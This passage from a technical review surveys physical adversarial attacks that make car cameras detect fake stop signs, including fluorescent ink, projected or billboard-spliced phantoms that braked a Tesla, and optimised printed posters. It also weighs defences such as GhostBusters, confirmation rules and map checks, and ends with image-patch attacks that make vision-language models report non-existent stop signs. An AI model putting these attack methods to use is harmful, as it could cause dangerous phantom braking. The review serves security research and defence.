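| 1,000 lux | 95.22% | 88.31% |
| 2,000 lux | 94.06% | 86.10% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.63% | 83.39% |

Hiding a real sign with the same ink was much harder, with success rates of only 31.48% and 25.92% at 3,000 lux. The measurements don't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the appearing attack works even in clear daylight. A level of 3,000 lux is closer to a gloomy day, since daylight is usually well above 10,000 lux and direct sun can reach about 100,000. The ink has to outshine the surrounding light, and the success rates were already falling as that light increased.

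Success rates also fell with speed. When the car was standing still, the attack succeeded in 98% of frames on YOLO v3 and 91% on Faster R-CNN. At 15 km/h, the highest speed tested, the rates were 83% and 77%. The results from the four tested speeds don't show how well the attack would work at 60 km/h.

Before the attack, a passer-by would see a blank sign, which is a little strange but hardly alarming, though the ink became slightly more visible over five days. The lamp's beam is invisible, but the glow has to be visible for the car's camera to record it, so someone looking at the sign at that moment could notice it light up. An attacker could switch the lamp on only as one chosen car approached, and the driver might then go back and find nothing to explain the braking.

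In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the ink with a fixed printed patch that is harmless until a nearby change triggers it, such as coloured light or a traffic cone next to the sign. They list the appearing attack among five possible goals, but their main examples hide a real stop sign or change its label. They also find that a patch gets harder to design as the number of goals increases. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) put printed patches under traffic lights to make a detector label red as green, which also changes the label of a real object.

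*FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink that looks like street graffiti to make a model detect a blank sign as a valid one, but it relies on a backdoor. The attacker has to plant altered images in the model's training data so the model learns to respond to the ink. That requires access to the carmaker's data, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to paint a sign.

The signs that Ma and colleagues generated in 2025 do not need a lamp or a backdoor. Detectors accepted most of the ones with changed text as stop signs, but few people did. A passer-by would still see a strange red sign and might be suspicious of it.

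The ink experiments used detectors that were already old, Faster R-CNN from 2015 and YOLO v3 from 2018. Published success rates for false stop signs on the newest detectors seem scarce, so it is hard to say whether those models resist such attacks better or whether an attacker would only have to compute a new pattern.

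## Stop signs shown by projectors and digital billboards

An accurate picture of a stop sign, with no computed pattern added, can deceive a car that takes it for a real object by the road. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested this with projectors and a television in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). They call such a picture a phantom, meaning an image without depth that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) takes for a real object. Their phantoms fooled both the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera with a small display that warns the driver but can't brake, and the Tesla Model X, which can brake.

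### Speed limits from a projector

The group began by testing the Mobileye with projected speed limit signs. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted the device to a Renault Captur and drove it at about 25 km/h towards a white screen showing one of these signs. The device recognised the image from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, depending on the image's size, but did not recognise anything less than 16 cm across. To stop for a sign recognised at 16 metres, a car would need to brake at 1.5 m/s² from 25 km/h, but at about 10 m/s² from 40 mph, which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road.

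The sign's colours made no difference, and the device accepted even a black and white version. It rejected all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. This agrees with the tests on generated stop signs, in which changing the shape reduced detection the most. When the researchers projected speed limits that don't exist, the display sometimes showed a real one instead, such as 80 for 88 or 110 for 190, and showed nothing for 27 or 43. The device therefore seems to match an image to the closest real sign and reject poor matches, which does not protect it against an accurate picture of a sign.

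Daylight is a bigger obstacle. The device recognised projected signs at every hour the researchers tested, but more often in the evening and at night. One of the projectors they later used on the Tesla was rated at only 100 lumens, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU. Spread over one square metre, 100 lumens adds 100 lux, less than 1% of ordinary daylight. A digital billboard avoids this problem because it is built to be readable in sunshine.

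For the road test, the researchers mounted a projector on a drone. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* says the drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a street with a 30 km/h limit, and the Mobileye reported the limit to the driver as 90. The device doesn't control the car, so the false reading had no other effect.

### A stop sign in an advertisement

The researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X (hardware version 2.5) travelling at 18 mph on cruise control. The car braked to 14 mph. In another test, it swerved to follow projected lane markings until the driver braked and took over.

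In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to avoid hacking a real billboard. A Model X with the newer hardware version 3 drove towards the television on Autopilot. The stop sign appeared in the upper left corner of the screen for half a second, and the car stopped in the middle of the road.

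This is much more direct evidence than a success rate on recorded video, because a car made by a major manufacturer detected the sign and braked for it. But it is a single demonstration, and the paper doesn't give the car's speed, its distance from the screen or the number of attempts. A 42-inch television is about 52 cm high, so the sign in its corner was smaller than a real stop sign, and the car was probably close when it recognised the sign.

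The researchers expect the attack to work on a digital billboard beside a highway, but they didn't test that. A large billboard could show the sign at full size, visible from much further away. But it would stand to one side of the road instead of straight ahead, and cars would pass it much faster.

The same kind of altered advertisement made the Mobileye display a false speed limit.

### How long the sign has to be visible

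To find the minimum exposure for the Tesla, the researchers put a white screen two metres in front of a Model X and projected 24 videos onto it. The stop sign appeared for one frame (about 42 milliseconds) at a time in the first video and for 24 frames (one second) in the last. The car detected every sign that stayed visible for more than about 0.42 seconds, or ten frames. It detected signs less reliably at shorter exposures.

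The ten-frame video showed the sign only 15 times, so even if all 15 were detected, the true detection rate could still be only about 82%. A screen two metres away also gives the camera a much better view than it would have on a road.

The Mobileye needed less time in *MobilBye*, where an exposure of 100 milliseconds was enough and shorter ones failed. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a WIRED article from October 2020, gives an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds). The small difference may come from the equipment, since a projector running at 24 frames a second can show an image for 83 or 125 milliseconds but nothing in between.

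The published figures for how long the stop sign appeared conflict more seriously. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues write on their project page that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla, but the demonstration paper gives 500. The shorter figure is probably a mix-up, because it matches the Mobileye result. The longer one is also slightly uncertain, because nine frames last 500 milliseconds only at 18 frames a second. At the more usual 24, they last 375 milliseconds.

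Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* explains that driver-assistance systems need to see an object for some minimum time so that they don't react to dirt on the lens. But a longer wait leaves less distance for braking. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds, 7 metres in 0.42 seconds and 17 metres in a full second. An attacker could get around even a one-second wait by leaving the sign up a little longer.

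A camera that takes 30 frames a second records only 15 in the half second that the sign was shown. That is far too few to make up a majority of the frames from a whole approach, so the tested Tesla must have decided from a much shorter span. Even a hard stop from 10 mph takes about 0.9 seconds, so the car also went on braking after the sign had disappeared, presumably because it kept the sign in memory.

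A person looking straight at a screen can easily see a stop sign that appears for half a second, so the attack relies on the driver watching the road and on the advertisement's pictures already changing. The researchers also developed an algorithm that finds the dullest parts of a frame, where a viewer is least likely to notice an addition. The demonstration paper calls the sign hard to perceive but describes no test with drivers, so it isn't clear how many would miss it.

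A driver who went back to look for the cause would most likely see an ordinary advertisement. Weedman needed several drives to work out which billboard was stopping his Tesla, even though that billboard showed its stop sign all the time.

### Why the other sensors did not overrule the camera

The tested Model X also had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound. The car braked for a projected pedestrian even though these sensors had nothing to detect, since the projection was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues think that Tesla probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it. This is a guess, because the software is closed, but such a policy would make sense.

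Suppose the camera alone makes a pedestrian 90% likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that the radar misses 20% of real pedestrians and correctly reports nothing for 95% of projections. If the radar reports nothing, the odds fall to

$$9\times\frac{0.20}{0.95}\approx 1.9,$$

or a probability of about 65%. These figures are invented, but driving on with a 65% chance of a person ahead would be reckless. The radar's silence should make the car less certain without making it ignore the camera.

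The other sensors help even less with a stop sign. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres. Radar may pick up an echo from the metal plate, but it can't detect the colour or the word, and a billboard produces an echo too. In the advertisement test, there was a solid object where the camera saw the sign. If an echo is about as likely from a screen as from a real sign, the fraction in the formula is close to 1 and an echo hardly changes the odds. The researchers describe a phantom as an object without depth, which fits the pedestrian better than the stop sign because a real stop sign is also almost flat.

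Lidar is a more promising defense. Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the driverless-taxi company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would not have been susceptible to the attack, because it measures distance and velocity and is unaffected by the image on a billboard. That seems right for a projected pedestrian. For a sign, the software would also have to compare the outline in the camera image with the outline the lidar measures.

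A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically would register a stop sign 75 cm across and 50 metres away as a patch of points about eight wide and four high. This should be enough to distinguish a small plate on a post from a large billboard, but not to show that the sign has eight corners. It also wouldn't help against a false sign printed on a board the size of a real one.

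Engineers would also have to let the lidar overrule the camera. Nassi warned in the same article that a system that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm "will probably have some accidents". Miller replied that driverless cars with lidar had already solved this problem. The researchers didn't test a car with lidar, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

### Four models that judge whether a sign is real

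The group's countermeasure, GhostBusters, needs only the camera. When a detector reports a sign, the software passes that part of the image to four small neural networks that each examine a different aspect of it. The last column of the table gives a likely difficulty with a stop sign on a digital billboard.

| Network | What it receives | What gives a projection away | Difficulty with a billboard |
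|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | No signpost, or an unlikely place for a sign | The billboard may stand where a sign could |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through | The screen is smooth |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | More light than a real sign reflects | Screens vary in brightness |
| Depth | The movement between frames as the car drives | The whole surface shifts together | A real sign is flat too |

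A fifth model combines values from an inner layer of each network, which contain more detail than a vote of "real" or "fake". The researchers kept the four aspects apart because they expected a single network to rely mostly on brightness, the easiest clue, and to fail when brightness was misleading.

The networks' training footage came from a dashboard camera. The real signs were filmed on night drives around a city, and the phantoms on drives past projections on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, the system caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. An earlier version with three networks also caught 97.6% but mislabelled 2% of real objects, according to the news item *Phantom Menace*.

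The researchers also tested GhostBusters with seven published sign detectors. Each detector alone mistook between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms for real signs, and adding GhostBusters brought the average below 1%. They also report a figure of 0.01%, which is hard to reconcile with GhostBusters missing 0.6% of phantoms, unless it comes from a less cautious threshold. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so speed shouldn't be a problem, although a car's computer has other work to do.

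The test produced no false alarms, but they could still occur on the road. If half of the test images showed real signs, the result rules out only error rates above about 1 in 850, with 95% confidence, so a car that passes 20 stop signs a day could still ignore one every six weeks. The researchers had also set the threshold to avoid false alarms, and a threshold chosen for one collection of images may not work as well on another.

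They then attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods. On average, the combined system was over 50% more accurate under attack than the individual networks. An attacker has to fool several networks at once while controlling only the projected pixels. Changing the image can't remove the brick wall behind it or stop the car's headlights from washing out the details. The defender's advantage may be smaller on a digital billboard, where the attacker has a clean surface and a bright picture.

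The system was also trained on projections at night, so its published accuracy doesn't show how well it would work on a screen in daylight. The context network might reject a genuine sign in an unusual place, such as the folding arm of a school bus. The depth network works only when the car is moving. If somebody put a real metal stop sign on a post where it didn't belong, all four networks could correctly classify it as real.

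None of the four looks specifically for a sign that appears from nowhere. A real sign grows gradually in the image as the car approaches, or comes into view from behind something else. A car that checked how each sign first appeared could probably reject many half-second signs. Attackers could show the sign for longer, but the driver would then be more likely to see it.

Another option, suggested by Nassi and colleagues, is to print a code on each sign with the sign's type, its position and a digital signature. A copy shown elsewhere would give the wrong position, so the car would reject it unless the attacker had also falsified the car's GPS position. But a car could not safely ignore a stop sign without a code until every real one had a code.

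### What Tesla and Mobileye replied

Mobileye denied that the speed limit test had revealed a problem. Later accounts, including Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, quote the company as telling the researchers that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest". The quotation may be a paraphrase, because an Ars Technica reporter had earlier used almost the same words to summarize a conference call with senior executives.

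According to that reporter, the executives would call something spoofing only if a human could not be expected to recognise it as an attack. The camera had recognised an image of a road sign, which they considered good enough. They also said this level of recognition would be sufficient for partly automated cars, where other inputs such as GPS could limit the effects of a false sign.

Mobileye had a point about the label. The researchers themselves write that phantoms "are definitely not bugs" and that programmers can't fix them by adding a line of code. Both sides agree that the software did what it was built to do, so the dispute is partly about the word "exploit". Mobileye's argument is reasonable for a device that only displays a number, but much weaker for a car that brakes, because a correctly labeled sign may not apply to the car's road, and the car can't always use a map to check.

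Tesla gave two different replies, and in the one from 2019 it declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration to switch on an experimental stop-sign function. The objection was fair at the time because ordinary owners didn't have the function, but it applied to only part of the research. It became much weaker in 2020, once some owners had the function. In a 2025 information request to Tesla, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, listed Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control as a feature of Full Self-Driving.

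In October 2020 Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people don't use it that way. An attentive driver could cut a phantom stop short by taking over, but the car would already have begun to brake, and the driver might first check whether they had missed a hazard.

### Whether current cars still react

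The cars in these experiments had hardware and software from 2019 and 2020, and Tesla has replaced much of both since then. Weedman's car stopped for a printed stop sign six months after the second reply, so the problem still existed in the spring of 2021.

Papers that cite *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) include *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, on detecting phantoms, and *OptiCloak*, on projections meant to blind a car's vision system, all from 2024. The more recent experiments with fluorescent ink and coloured light provide little evidence about whether a current car would stop for a projected sign.

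Repeating the advertisement test on a current car would be fairly cheap, since the original needed only a television and a closed road. To be more informative than the original, the new test would have to report the car's speed, its distance from the screen, and the number of runs in which the car did not stop.

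## Fake stop signs tested on cars on sale

Researchers tested most of the printed attacks described so far on detectors running on their own computers. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether published attacks also work on the sign recognition in cars on sale. They presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference, as the first large-scale measurement of this kind. The few earlier tests each covered a single car model, including one from 2019 by Morgulis and colleagues, who claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

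The group tried only hiding attacks on real cars. Its results for appearing attacks come from academic detectors and a mathematical model. The university's press release is easy to misread on this point, because it says attacks can hide signs from some vehicles while "making nonexistent signs appear out of nowhere" to others (UC Irvine, 2025).

### Hiding attacks on four cars

The researchers tested four models from leading brands. To protect the makers, they listed five models in the paper, including one decoy, so readers can't tell which car gave which result. They estimate that their tests cover at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The four cars had five functions to attack in total, three for speed limit signs and two for stop signs.

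Wang and colleagues picked three published attacks: the poster that Eykholt's group made for YOLO v2, the hiding attack by Zhao's group, and one that Jia and colleagues presented in 2022. These were the only hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on a detector they weren't made for, so they had the best chance against closed software. Wang's group computed each attack once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN. With five functions, these six versions make 30 combinations.

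The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, with stop signs and 25 mph signs. An attack succeeded only if the car's display did not show the sign correctly.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed. The other two worked in all three trials, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. No attack hid the stop sign from the other car that recognised stop signs, and none hid a speed limit sign from any car.

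Three trials are too few to show that an attack always works, since an attack with a 40% success rate would succeed in all three about 6% of the time. But the difference between the cars is hard to dismiss as chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than academic models are, and that success on one car is weak evidence of success on another. Jia's group had reported success against a commercial system, and that result didn't generalise either.

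### How a car remembers a sign

The failures may be due to what a car does after it detects a sign. Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, then hid it for 60 seconds. The car kept the sign for the whole minute, far longer than ordinary tracking would have. They inferred that the software uses spatial memorization, which means it stores the sign's type and position until the car has finished reacting.

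A timer set to more than a minute would produce the same result in a stationary car, so the claim about position depends on the other observation, that the car drops the sign after passing it. The researchers describe the design as common in today's cars, but for stop signs Wang and colleagues found it in only one of the two cars that recognised them.

Carmakers have a good reason to build in such a memory. If a camera has a 50-degree view and a stop sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the sign leaves the picture when the car is still 6.4 metres away. Without the memory, the car might then drive through the junction. A lorry can also block the camera's view of the sign for a few seconds.

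The memory works the same way for a false sign, though. A car that keeps its first detection can't cancel the stop when the picture becomes clearer. The Tesla that slowed for the Burger King sign did eventually cancel its stop. That could mean it had corrected the error, or only that it had passed the sign's estimated position.

### Why memory favours false signs

Suppose the software gets $n$ independent chances to detect a sign during an approach, and remembers it after a single detection. If a false sign fools it with probability $p$ at each chance, and a hiding attack works with probability $h$ at each chance, then over the whole approach

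$$P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^n,\qquad P_{\text{hide}}=h^n.$$

With $p$ at 20% and ten chances, the appearing attack has an 89% probability of succeeding at least once. A hiding attack has to succeed all ten times. If it works 20% of the time at each chance, it succeeds in about one in ten million approaches, and if it works 90% of the time, it succeeds in only 35% of them. To match the appearing attack, the hiding attack would have to work almost 99% of the time at each chance.

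The advantage depends heavily on the software accepting a sign after a single detection. If it requires three detections out of ten, the appearing attack's 89% falls to 32%.

Real camera frames aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture in the same light, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will usually fool it in the next. In the extreme case, where all ten chances turn out alike, the appearing and hiding attacks each succeed 20% of the time, whether the car requires one detection or three. Any real poster falls somewhere between this case and complete independence.

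The researchers remarked that faking a stop sign was easier than they expected. They concluded this from the reasoning above and from tests on academic detectors, so it doesn't mean they made any of the four cars stop.

### Earlier results under the new metrics

Wang and colleagues replace the usual share of successful frames with two system-level metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the approach into segments of length $v\,t$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the shortest time the software needs to memorise a sign. The number of segments in an approach of length $d$ is then

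$$m=\frac{d}{v\,t}.$$

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, but an appearing attack needs only one. In simplified form, with $f_i$ for the attack's success rate in segment $i$ and the segments treated as independent, SysHA is the product of all the $f_i$, and SysAA is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i).$$

An appearing attack is more likely to work on slower cars, because they take longer to reach the false sign. If a car needs 0.4 seconds to memorise a sign, the attack has about nine chances to succeed over 50 metres at 30 mph and about five at 60 mph. With a 20% chance of success each time, the attack's overall success rate is 87% at 30 mph and 67% at 60 mph. A sudden stop is also less dangerous at lower speeds.

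The group's slides give a simple example of how an average success rate can mislead. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half has an average of 50%. At the system level, a hiding attack with these results has a success rate of 0%, because the car has already memorised the sign from far away, while an appearing attack has a success rate of 100%.

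When the researchers applied the new metrics to earlier white-box hiding attacks, the success rate dropped from about 56% to about 7%. For hiding attacks transferred to an unfamiliar detector, it was about 13%. The gap between appearing and hiding attacks could reach 93.8 percentage points or more. In one comparison of two attacks from the same earlier work, the hiding attack appeared easier under the old metric, but the new metric reversed the order. Some apparent improvements also shrank under the new metrics, including one design feature that had seemed to add over 20 percentage points but added about 1.

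This changes how to interpret the results of the attacks on detectors described earlier. A sticker that works in a quarter of frames looks weak if the car takes a majority vote, but it could be quite effective against a car that remembers a single detection. For a car without such a memory, like one of the two that recognised stop signs, the average success rate across frames may still be the better measure of an attack.

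However, SysAA counts a detection at 5 metres as a full success, even though the car may by then be too close to stop, or even to brake much, before it passes the sign. For a phantom stop, the distance at which the car first detects the sign matters at least as much as whether it detects the sign at all.

### False signs shown to production cars

Other groups have shown false signs to real cars, and the weakest evidence from these tests is an informal video. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) describes the video, in which the British YouTube channel Tech Tekk used fake road signs to change a Model 3's speed limit and create false stop points. The video shows that the error is possible but gives no success rate.

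Sato and colleagues printed some of the stop-sign images they had made with image generators and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73% of them as stop signs. This is the most direct published figure for printed false stop signs on a production car, though it measures only detection, not how often the car would have braked. The 73% rate is rather striking because making the images took only a text prompt, with no knowledge of Tesla's software and no optimisation against a detector.

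The rate may not carry over to other images made this way. In a later simulation with eight detectors, Ma and colleagues found that the same method succeeded only 15.3% of the time when the sign lacked the word STOP and 45.8% when it had it. They used their own prompt and pasted the signs into scenes at random sizes and angles, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. The version with STOP is also a weaker example of an attack on detectors, because 68% of the people they asked took it for a real stop sign.

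In the same paper, from November 2025, Ma and colleagues tested their own optimised signs on two production cars. This is the closest thing to a follow-up of the NDSS study, and the two groups share members. The researchers drove each car past a sign ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success wouldn't be counted several times. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

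None of those signs was a stop sign. The researchers used a 5 km/h speed limit for one car, because it couldn't recognise stop signs at all, and a "Children Crossing" warning for the other. The result still matters for stop signs because it shows that a printed pattern made without access to a carmaker's software can reliably make a current car detect a false sign. By contrast, 28 of the 30 hiding combinations had failed to fool a car. The memory arithmetic predicts a difference in this direction, but the false-sign attacks also used a newer and better method, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to memory.

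For stop signs, the group filmed 60 cm posters with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. At distances up to 30 metres, YOLO v5 reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The researchers argue that even the night-time rate would mean a 100% success rate in a car with spatial memorization. That is plausible if some of the detections occur at a useful distance, but they didn't test the posters on a car.

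Newer detectors offered only limited protection. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, posters made for YOLO v5 fooled YOLO v11, a 2024 model, in 81% of frames, with a rate of 100% within 10 metres and 62% at 25 to 30 metres. They fooled DETR, which has a quite different design, in 99% of frames. DETR's rate was only 42% in the simulation with random sizes and angles, so the outdoor test was probably easy for the attacker.

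Both groups kept the car brands secret. Wang and colleagues told the companies their results and promised the affected maker anonymity. They report no reply from a carmaker except an agreement about that anonymity, so it isn't known whether anyone has changed the software. Anonymity gives the maker time to fix the problem, but owners can't find out whether their car is the one that misses stop signs, and other researchers can't check whether an update has helped.

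### A sign on the display and a car that brakes

These counts measure what a car detected or displayed. The braking software may use a stricter rule than the display, or may not react to that kind of sign at all. Among the deliberate tests on production cars, the clearest case of a car braking for a false stop sign is the Tesla that stopped for a television advertisement.

Ma and colleagues studied braking in a simulator, with a virtual car that detects signs and drives itself. The car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs, from varying starting positions. It never stopped for the older poster by Zhao's group or for the signs made with Sato's method, with or without the word STOP.

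They attribute this mainly to range. Outdoors, YOLO v3 recognised the older poster only from about 15 metres and the new one from 30 metres, even though the attackers had designed the older poster for that detector. To stop within 15 metres, a car at 40 mph would have to decelerate at 10.7 m/s², which is more than most tyres can manage on a dry road. From 30 metres it would need half that, which is very hard braking but possible. On the SysAA metric, both posters could score close to 100%.

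Ten out of ten runs in a simulator is consistent with a true rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, and the simulated car isn't a copy of any car on sale. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust claims about phantom stops that are based only on the share of frames.

### Requiring several detections

The simplest defence is to act only on repeated detections. The table shows how some possible rules would perform with ten independent chances to detect each sign. The detector detects the weak false sign 20% of the time and the strong one 80% of the time. It detects the worn sign, which is real, only half the time.

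| Detections required | Weak false sign accepted | Strong false sign accepted | Worn real sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 89% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Three of ten | 32% | Over 99.9% | 5.5% |
| Three in a row | 5% | 96% | 49% |
| Six of ten | 0.6% | 97% | 62% |

Stricter confirmation rules work well against weak attacks and accidental look-alikes that flicker in and out. They do almost nothing against a poster that works in most frames, and Ma and colleagues already report such posters. The number of real signs missed also rises quickly as the rules get stricter. Confirmation is even less useful when frames are correlated, because the second and third detections then add little new evidence. A rule that requires detections at different distances would provide more evidence than one that accepts three neighbouring frames.

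Requiring confirmation also helps attackers who try to hide real stop signs. A hiding attack might still let the detector find a real sign 20% of the time. That attack would succeed in only 11% of approaches if the car acts on one detection, but in 68% if the car requires three. A carmaker more worried about missed stop signs than about phantom stops could therefore reasonably choose to act on a single detection, the rule most vulnerable to false signs.

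The car also keeps moving while it waits for more detections. If it has a chance to detect the sign every 0.4 seconds, a car at 30 mph travels almost 11 metres between its first detection and its third.

### Checking the map

The tests give little evidence that carmakers check detected signs against a map. Wang and colleagues placed their test signs on a rooftop, where no map shows a stop sign, and the cars still recognised them. Of 13 brands with camera-based sign recognition, they found evidence of only one combining the camera's results with map data.

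A strict map check would also make a car ignore some real stop signs. Suppose a car detects 1,000 real stop signs for every false one, and its map contains 98% of the real ones. If the car ignored every unmapped sign, it would drive past 20 real stop signs for each phantom stop it avoided. Those 20 would include temporary signs at roadworks and signs at new junctions.

The map could also wrongly confirm a false sign. Many junctions have a stop sign on the side road and none on the main road. If the car's position or the map's record of the sign's direction is slightly off, the car could match a false sign facing the main road to the map's entry for the side road. An outdated map might also still list a stop sign that the authorities have replaced with traffic lights.

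The map is more useful for deciding how many camera detections to require. A car could accept a mapped stop sign after one detection and require three for an unmapped one. With the figures used above, it would miss about 0.2% of worn real signs, compared with 5.5% if it required three detections everywhere. The weak false sign would still succeed only 32% of the time, but a strong poster would nearly always succeed. To reject a strong poster, the car would need evidence that is harder to imitate, such as the layout of the junction or the wording on the sign.

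## Driving models that read the words on signs

A car that could read would have a good reason not to stop for the Burger King sign, because it doesn't have the word STOP on it. Engineers can add a text check to an ordinary sign classifier or use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in words. Either could prevent some false stops, but a system that reads can also obey words that aren't official traffic instructions.

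### A text check beside the classifier

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) describes a check in which one network finds the parts of the image that contain letters, a second reads them, and the software compares the word with the classifier's label. If the label is "stop" and the word is STOP, the system reports no attack. The text reader had no special training on road signs, but it detected text with 99% accuracy in unaltered images of signs that contained text.

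The Burger King sign would probably fail this check, since its text contradicts the label. A blank red octagon has no text to compare, and the software can't tell whether a sign never had any words or the reader missed them, so it passes the image on to its other checks. The researchers recommend text reading only alongside other defences.

A car probably shouldn't reject a stop sign just because it can't find a word on it, since the letters are usually illegible until the car is close. If it rejected the sign only after clearly reading a different word, it would miss few worn stop signs, but it would still stop for the blank octagon. It would also need to know the words used on stop signs in every country where it is sold, and to match them fairly strictly, because the three-letter rule in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* would accept SHOP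 as STOP.

Language can also help a classifier that does not read text on the road. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses written descriptions of signs only during training. With one network, this raised accuracy on the German signs by 4 percentage points on normal images and by 12.5 points, from about 61%, under an attack that casts shadows on the sign. The network did worse when trained with irrelevant text than with no text, so the content of the descriptions matters. But these tests measure whether a classifier still recognises real signs, and a more tolerant classifier might also mistake more look-alikes for real signs.

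### How often vision-language models report a false stop sign

A vision-language model receives a camera image $I$ and a written instruction $p$, such as a question about what the car should do next. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write its answer as

$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big).$$

Here $f_v$ turns the image into numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the instruction, and the language model $f_l$ combines the two. The model can call a sign a stop sign based on its general appearance, as a classifier does, without reading the word on it.

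The most direct figures for false stop signs come from Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*. They showed twelve general-purpose models 992 street photographs without a stop sign and asked for the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. None of the models named a stop sign in any photograph. This is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true rate of up to one in 330. The photographs were ordinary street scenes, not chosen to include lookalikes such as red logos and blank octagons. A model could also have misidentified something as a stop sign without naming it, because the question asked only for the most influential object.

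The researchers then altered about 1% of each photograph so that a model would represent it internally more like a picture with a stop sign. They computed the change using other image models that are public. The table shows how often four of the twelve models then reported a stop sign. PAD is a defence that looks for suspicious patches.

| Model | Unaltered | Altered | Altered, with PAD | Printed patch |
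|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.3% | 16.8% | 2 of 10 scenes |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0% | 37.2% | 12.2% | 3 of 10 scenes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 25.4% | Not given | 2 of 10 scenes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 14.5% | 7.6% | 1 of 10 scenes |

The false sign also affected the driving advice. When asked to choose among five actions, GPT-4o based its choice on the non-existent stop sign in 37.4% of cases. The ability to read didn't protect these models, because the attack changes the output of $f_v$ and doesn't depend on any legible word.

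The attack would probably succeed less often on a road than the 40.3% suggests. The researchers computed each patch for one known photograph, not for the changing views from a moving car. Printing the patches cut GPT-4o's false reports from five of ten scenes to two, and with so few scenes the true rate for printed patches could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which answers counted as successes, including its own. They left out models trained specifically for driving because they considered them too narrow.

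In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models for driving tasks. Under attack, these models' accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, while that of conventional networks fell by 33% to 74%. These figures combine results for signs, lanes and vehicles, so they don't show how often the models saw a false stop sign. An attack that targets a vision-language model's image encoder, as *PhysPatch* does, might do more damage.

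Driving models sometimes describe things that aren't there even without an attack. In the stop-sign scenario of *VLADriveBench* (2026), a model called ORION invented something in 27.1% of cases at long range and 3.2% at close range, while two versions of another model, Alpamayo, never exceeded 1.3%. These rates count any invented content, and across all scenarios ORION mostly invented vehicles, so false stop signs can account for only part of them.

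General-purpose models seem more likely to miss objects than to report ones that aren't there. Two of the models tested in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) each produced five false positives but more than 600 false negatives. Answers took six seconds on average, and a car at 40 mph travels 107 metres in that time. A model this slow couldn't confirm a sign before the car had to brake, though a smaller model on the car's own computer could be faster.

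### Blank, hidden and misplaced signs

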